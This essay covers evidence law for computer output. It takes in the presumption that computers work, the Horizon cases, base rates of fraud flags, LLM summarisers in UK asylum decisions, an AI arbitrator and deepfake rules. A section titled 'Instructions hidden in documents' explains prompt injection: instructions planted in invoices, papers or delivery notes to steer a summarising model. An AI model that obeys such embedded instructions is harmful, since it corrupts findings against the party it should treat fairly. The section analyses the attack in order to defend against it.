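English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party in a criminal case to show that a computer was operating properly before using a statement it had produced. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, partly because it thought that most computer errors were either immediately detectable or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that computers worked properly, as they had long done for mechanical devices.

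The fact that most computers work most of the time is not enough to justify the presumption, because prosecutors do not pick transactions at random. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts each month. In one month, a bug creates a false shortfall in 12 of them, and theft causes a real one in another 12. The system is right about 99.9 per cent of branches, but nobody has stolen anything in half of the 24 that show a shortfall. If false shortfalls are as common as theft, a shortfall on its own means only a 50 per cent chance that someone stole.

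The Law Commission's reasoning also fails for this kind of error. A subpostmaster could see that the total was wrong but not whether the software had caused it. She could displace the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. This imbalance is the main argument for putting the burden of proof on the party that relies on the computer. That party can keep fault logs, pay for tests and call the supplier's engineers as witnesses, but the presumption gives it little reason to do so.

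But section 69 would probably not have saved Misra had it still been in force. A prosecutor could satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer, and someone at Fujitsu or the Post Office would very likely have signed one. A new burden at trial would help people who plead guilty only if the prosecutor had to disclose the system's known faults before they decided how to plead.

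In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed that any change should cover evidence that software generates, but not breathalyser readings or material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The call closed on 15 April 2025. No legislation changing the presumption appears to have followed, though anyone defending a case that depends on software should check the current law.

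The main objection to reversing the presumption is cost. Phone records, bank statements and timestamps appear in many criminal trials. If prosecutors had to prove that every computer involved had worked, they would spend large sums on facts that nobody seriously doubts, and defendants with no real defence could use the requirement to cause delay. This is a good objection to a universal rule, but a much weaker one to a rule limited to cases where the output is central and the accused disputes it. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a similar rule with two stages. The party relying on a system would first disclose information such as its known errors and how it records changes. If that information raised real doubt, the party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence.

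Requiring the prosecutor to produce a log of known bugs would have suited the Horizon cases. Such a log is easy to hand over, since the supplier needs one anyway to fix the bugs. Disclosure does depend on honesty, and the Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. But a prosecutor who must produce a named document cannot so easily claim to have overlooked it, and a court could exclude the system's figures if the prosecutor failed to produce it.

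### From admissibility to weight

Even properly tested output from a working computer may prove very little. Suppose 10,000 people receive housing support, and 100 of them commit fraud. A model flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest claimants, which is 495 people. The total is

90 + 495 = 585 flags,

of which only 90, or about 15 per cent, are right.

The provider could truthfully call this model 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate. A judge applying the redraft of Rule 707 might well admit the flag, since the model catches most fraud in tests and seldom flags an honest person. The flag is also relevant, because it raises the probability of fraud from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. However, anyone who treated a flag as proof of fraud would be wrong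 in about 85 of every 100 cases.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is among the people the office checks. If a share *b* of them commit fraud, and the model flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, the share of flags that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the office runs the same model only on people someone has reported, and one in five of them has committed fraud. Then 82 per cent of its flags are right. The software has not changed, so the office cannot judge from the provider's test alone how much a flag should count. The same problem is larger in facial recognition. If a program wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, a search of five million photographs will produce about 50 false matches.

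A weak flag can still be useful together with other evidence. This one is 18 times as common among fraudulent claimants as among honest ones (90 per cent against 5), so it multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. If the office finds an independent piece of evidence that is equally strong, the odds become

1/99 × 18 × 18 ≈ 3.3,

which is a probability of about 77 per cent. With the illustrative harms used earlier for acting on group statistics, the office needs 9 per cent to justify an inspection and 75 per cent to justify a suspension. The flag alone is enough to open a file. It comes nowhere near justifying a suspension, but with a second piece of evidence it just gets there. The office can use the same flag for both purposes only if the clerk knows which of these positions she is in, and the words "high risk" do not tell her.

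### Rules for institutions that are not courts

Most decisions about benefits, jobs and loans never reach a court, and courtroom evidence law doesn't bind the people who make them. American agencies can generally admit any evidence in a formal hearing unless it is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitive. Many British tribunals may consider evidence that a civil court would exclude. Employers and lenders have no rules of evidence to follow unless a statute sets them, as California's SB 947 partly does for dismissals.

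Requiring expert evidence on each of the 585 flags would make little sense. At €500 a case, it would cost €292,500, and most of the experts would repeat one another. Validation before use, which tests whether the system works for its intended population and purpose, puts most of that work into one study. If the study cost €60,000, that would be about €103 a flag. It could also have found the fault that duplicates wages, if the testers had included people with two employers in the sample and compared the inputs with their payslips.

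Validation cannot show what is wrong in a particular file, and it goes out of date. A model that worked in January may fail after the payroll agency changes its format in June. Small employers, such as a firm that hires five people a year, also have too few cases to validate a model properly. They have to depend on the provider's tests, which may have used quite different applicants.

Notice costs much less and catches different mistakes. If the office tells the claimant before suspending her that software flagged her because of her July income, she can produce a payslip. But notice doesn't help an applicant when the threshold is badly chosen. Ontario's proposed civil rules would go further by requiring a party offering AI evidence to disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).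 A description of the training would be of little use to the claimant, who would benefit more from knowing how often a flag like hers is correct.

With modest effort, an institution can often estimate what share of its flags are correct. If the benefits office inspects 100 flagged files chosen at random and finds fraud in 15, the true share is probably between 8 and 22 per cent, which is too low to justify suspending people on the flag alone. At three hours a file, the inspection takes 300 hours. Measuring how much fraud the model misses is far harder, because only 10 of the 9,415 people without a flag have committed any. But the office does not need that figure to decide whether its flags justify suspensions.

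Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state levels of accuracy in the instructions for use, but a provider that reported only "95 per cent" might comply and still mislead clerks. The office should therefore show both the clerk and the claimant the share of flags that the office's own inspections have confirmed.

Lenders and employers can do less to check whether their refusals were wrong. A lender could find out how many were wrong only by lending to a few applicants it would normally turn away, and some of them would not repay. An employer could interview a small random sample of the candidates its software rejected, but this would take time, and an interview is only a rough guide to how someone would have done the job.

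Disclosed error rates suit benefits offices best, and they should affect how an office may use its system's output. If the office cannot say how often its fraud flags are right, a tribunal should give a flag no weight as proof of fraud. A new model has no record of accuracy yet, so in the first year the office could use it only to choose files for inspection, and the inspections would produce that record.

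## Systems that collect and summarise evidence themselves

Suppose the benefits office still uses its fraud score to choose files but buys an assistant to inspect them. The assistant runs on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text that can read and write documents. A clerk gives it the claimant's name and asks whether the claimant has earned more than she declared. The assistant reads her file, searches a company register and the web, and drafts a one-page finding for the clerk to sign.

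The fraud model used the same inputs for everyone, so the office could have listed them before scoring anybody. The assistant selects material separately for each case. It might use 12 documents for one claimant and 40 for the next, including a web page about someone else with the same name. The office can find out what the assistant used only afterwards, and only if the software keeps a log. Bans on particular inputs, such as the EU's ban on using social networks to assess borrowers, also become harder to enforce, because an open-ended search may return information nobody asked for.

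Omissions are even harder to notice. If the assistant leaves out an email on file in which the employer explains the double entry for July, every sentence on the clerk's page may still be true, and nothing there would prompt her to look for the email.

Even a good tool may omit something important quite often. Suppose a case depends on 20 facts and the tool includes each with a probability of 98 per cent. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all 20 appear is

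0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent,

so one summary in three lacks a fact that matters. The provider could truthfully advertise that its tool retains 98 per cent of the facts.

### The asylum tools

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two tools of this kind. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers officials' questions by finding and summarising the ministry's notes on the applicant's country. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) says that all asylum decision-makers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026. Its publisher, Open Rights Group, campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. Neither tool searches the open web, so the ministry still controls the source material, but the model selects what to include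 in its summaries and answers.

The published error figures for ACS come from a pilot and from checks after the rollout. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the pilot, and the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the later checks.

| | Pilot, May to October 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
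|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before officials used them | 203, from an estimated 70,000 cases |
| Result | 9% failed | 22% failed a first check; 30 of 56 failed a second |
| What counted as failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Unclear |

The live figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear what the second check covered. If it was a closer look at doubtful summaries and its result was final, 30 of the 203 summaries failed, or 15 per cent. If it covered only summaries that had passed the first check, about 75 failed, or 37 per cent. The test for failure may also have changed, so the figures do not prove that the tool got worse. Even at 15 per cent, if the sample was typical, the ministry's own experts would have rejected the summaries in about 10,000 of the 70,000 cases. None of the figures separates omitted facts from invented ones.

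The pilot also compared a sample of decisions made with and without ACS and found similar quality. However, specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the comparison could not show what an official does with one. Critics often repeat that 23 per cent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries, but only 26 people answered that survey, so the figure represents about six of them.

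The APS pilot measured officials' confidence but not whether the answers were correct. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of APS had stopped.

An official who reads a 50-page transcript at the end of a long day will miss things too, and the Home Office has not published a comparable error rate for unaided officials. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, mentions the argument that AI could in principle reduce errors and unequal treatment in asylum decisions, which have often been biased and arbitrary. This is a fair reason to test such tools. The test would need to give officials unscreened summaries and compare how many material facts they missed with and without the tool.

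### Whether a summary is part of the decision

The Home Office maintains that the tools do not replace any part of the decision. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes ACS as an aid that officials cannot use to decide a claim. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) said officials cannot use the tools "in isolation".

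*Legal Opinion*, which Open Rights Group commissioned from lawyers and published in March 2026, disagrees. An official must consider every material fact about an applicant's fear of persecution. The lawyers point out that ACS writes new text instead of indexing the transcript, and may filter out crucial information. If an official relies on the summary and neglects the transcript, she may fail to consider relevant evidence or base her decision on a factual mistake, and either could make the decision unlawful. The lawyers also think fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the tool and give them its output.

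The ministry's own figures make its position hard to defend. Officials with ACS spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32 per cent (about 49 minutes instead of 72). Some of that saving may be harmless, for example if an official who has already read the transcript uses the summary to refresh her memory before writing the decision. But if she reads the summary instead of some pages, it replaces part of her examination of the evidence, even though she makes the final choice. The officials interviewed after the pilot did not think the summaries had influenced them, but they could not easily have noticed the effect of any facts they missed.

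*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, says that the Home Office does not require officials to check the AI summary against the full transcript. The Home Office could answer much of the criticism by recording whether each official opened the transcript before deciding. Without such a record, a tribunal could reasonably presume that the summary influenced the decision, since the applicant cannot show what the official read.

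Canadian immigration officials made a similar argument in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), about a tool called Chinook 3+. They described it as a user interface that gave officers a "visual representation" of an applicant's information. Cen and colleagues observe that the display could include a risk score from another program, and that officers could choose from ready-made reasons for refusal. A tool that displays information can therefore influence the decisions officers make.

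British rules on automated decisions probably would not help most asylum applicants here, because an official who carefully considers an incomplete summary still takes a meaningful part in the decision. The problem is that the summary is incomplete, which is a matter for rules of evidence and procedure.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by a private arbitrator's decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, introduced an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) limited it to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* now also lists commercial disputes of the same kind.

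Despite the name, a person issues every award. American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The software summarises what they submitted, and they check the summaries.
3. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

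Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator. This requirement protects two large companies, but a small subcontractor may have little choice if the main contractor writes the arbitrator into its standard contract, and an asylum applicant has no choice about whether an AI system is used.

The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent, 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution, and "100% Human Judgment". The last figure does not measure accuracy, and the list of benefits includes no error rate. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* quotes an AAA representative as saying that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision. A responsible arbitrator may still rethink little of the draft, because reviewers sometimes defer heavily to software. The AAA could publish how often parties correct the summaries and how often arbitrators change who wins or the amount awarded.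 Like any override rate, these figures would not show whether the awards were right.

### A record that both sides have seen

Courts and tribunals already have principles for evidence that one person collects and another relies on. Four rules based on these principles would address most of the risks here.

A decision-maker should use only material that both sides have seen and had a chance to answer. A judge who privately telephoned a witness would break this rule, and so would an AI assistant that searched the web and used the results in a finding without showing them to the claimant.

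The AI arbitrator does fairly well, because the parties supply the documents and comment on the summaries before the software drafts an award. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that parties often feel an arbitrator has not understood their evidence, and that commenting on the summaries lets them check whether it has been understood. But the parties do not see everything that shapes the draft. According to HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025), the AAA says it trained the model on more than 1,500 construction awards. If those awards tended to reject late claims for delay, the draft may do so too, and the losing party cannot argue that the earlier cases were different. A human arbitrator also brings habits from earlier cases, so this seems tolerable as long as the award gives reasons based on the contract and the evidence.

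The asylum tools do not satisfy the rule, because applicants do not see the summaries and the Home Office does not tell them that the tools exist. Fixing this would cost money, since many applicants would need an interpreter, and going through a summary with one could easily take longer than the 23 minutes that ACS saves. The Home Office could reduce the cost by sending summaries only to people it intends to refuse, before it makes the refusal final.

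Fraud investigators would face a different problem, because showing a claimant a tip-off too early may let her destroy evidence. That risk justifies withholding the tip-off until the search is over, but not deciding her case on material she has never seen.

### Sources that a person can open

Courts expect findings to rest on evidence in the record. Each statement in a drafted finding should therefore link to the page or recording that supports it, and the person who signs the finding should be able to open that source.

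The AI arbitrator's drafts cite the record, but ACS summaries in the pilot had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some officials said they saved less time because they had to find the passages themselves. The legal opinion for Open Rights Group found no sign in March 2026 that the Home Office had added references.

References help only if someone checks them, because a language model can cite a real page that does not support its statement. Checking a summary of 40 statements at half a minute each takes 20 minutes, nearly all the time that ACS saves. To catch invented facts, an official could check only the statements that would change the result, which seems a sensible compromise.

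References do not show what a summary left out, and they cannot support a claim that something is missing from the record. For example, a summary may report that an applicant never mentioned being arrested, which leads an official to doubt her later account of prison. No single page can show this, so the official has to search the whole transcript, including for words such as "detained" or "taken away", before holding the silence against the applicant.

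### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model may follow instructions that appear in the evidence it is given. It receives its operator's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way of telling them apart. Computer scientists call an attack that exploits this prompt injection. For example, a company could submit an invoice with "find for the supplier" typed at the bottom. A judge would treat those words as part of the invoice, and probably as evidence of the supplier's bad faith, but a language model may treat them as an instruction.

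In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, some in white text on a white background, telling AI systems to give the papers a good review. A party to a construction dispute could hide a similar instruction in a delivery note, telling the software that summarises the evidence to leave out the other side's complaints about delay.

The AAA's procedure offers some protection, because the other party would probably notice that its complaints were missing from the summary. An instruction that affected only the later draft award would be harder to spot, and the arbitrator would have to compare the reasoning with the documents to find it. ACS is less exposed because it reads a transcript of an interview that an official conducted. An applicant could speak an instruction during the interview, but it would be visible in the transcript. The risk would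 grow if the Home Office let the tool read documents that applicants upload.

An institution can remove hidden text from a file before the model reads it, and can prevent the software that reads documents from sending messages or changing records. Neither measure stops an instruction written in visible text. Removing hidden text can also destroy evidence, since a deleted comment in a contract may show what the parties meant.

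### The original beside the summary

If the accused disputes a written transcript of a secretly recorded conversation, a Bulgarian court must obtain the original recording, let the parties listen to it and compare it with the transcript. The court appoints an expert if it finds discrepancies, and may exclude the evidence because of an inaccuracy (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026, *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings*).

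For ACS, this means an applicant who disputes a summary should be able to point the official to the transcript. The Home Office should also keep any recording of the interview, because the transcript may contain an interpreter's mistake. It should keep the summary, the instructions it gave the model and the model's version as well. A language model may summarise the same transcript differently the next time, so an appeal tribunal cannot reliably recreate what the official saw.

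Storage is cheap, but these files may describe torture or sexual violence, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. Arbitration parties also usually want their documents kept confidential. A fixed deletion date after the last possible appeal would limit the risk. The larger burden is the official's time, because keeping the originals protects people only if the official opens them.

### Forged recordings and documents

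Even a complete record with perfect references can contain a fake. Language models and image generators have made it easy to produce a convincing payslip or voice message. A deepfake is a fabricated recording or picture that appears to show a real person. The American committee on evidence rules drafted Rule 901(c) for disputes about whether an item is real, while proposed Rule 707 concerned the reliability of a machine's conclusions.

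According to Mondaq, a party can now authenticate an item by showing only that a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and Rule 901(c) would add two steps. The opponent would first have to make a threshold showing that someone had fabricated the item with AI. The party offering the item would then have to prove to the judge that it was more likely than not genuine.

Suppose a judge thinks a voice message is 40 per cent likely to be genuine, but accepts that a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Under the present rule, she would admit it and let the jury decide, but under Rule 901(c), she would exclude it once the opponent had made the first showing.

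The committee has studied the proposal over six meetings, but on 7 May 2026 it declined to publish the draft for comment. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 judges reported a deepfake challenge, although a majority favoured a rule. In October, technical experts from OpenAI and Meta described how fabricated audio and video are becoming harder to detect, and the committee still appeared split. Baker Botts suggests that the low number of reported challenges may explain why.

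The survey is good evidence that parties seldom raise the issue in federal court, but poor evidence of how many fakes courts see, because nobody challenges a forgery that deceives everyone. The committee can reasonably wait before changing the burden of proof, but federal rules take years to adopt, so a sudden rise in forgeries would reach the courts well before a new rule took effect.

A rule that made it too easy to challenge recordings would let people dismiss genuine ones as fakes. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla argued in 2023 that it could not vouch for recordings of Elon Musk's statements about its driver-assistance software because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found this argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about whether he had made them.

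The first step of Rule 901(c) would stop a party from casting doubt on a recording merely by saying that deepfakes exist. It could also favour the richer side. An employer can pay an expert to question a worker's phone recording of a racist remark, and the worker then needs an expert of her own. If the employer submits a fake recording, she may be unable to afford the expert report she needs to meet the first step. A judge could reduce the imbalance by accepting cheaper evidence at both steps, such as the original file on the phone or testimony from someone who was in the room.

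Software that detects fakes is unlikely to settle such disputes. If forgeries are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will flag more genuine recordings than forged ones, for the same reason that most of the benefits office's fraud flags were wrong. Summaries make detection harder, because a transcript of a voice message no longer contains the sounds that might reveal a forgery. Documents-only arbitration has a further weakness, because nobody questions the person who supposedly signed a delivery note. A party who suspects forgery would do better to refuse the AI arbitrator and ask for a hearing.

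The benefits office has no authentication rule like Rule 901. The claimant brings a genuine payslip showing one payment for July, but the payroll record shows two. An assistant that checks documents against official data may flag the payslip as a possible forgery, and the clerk might then treat that flag as further evidence of fraud. She should telephone the employer before doing so.
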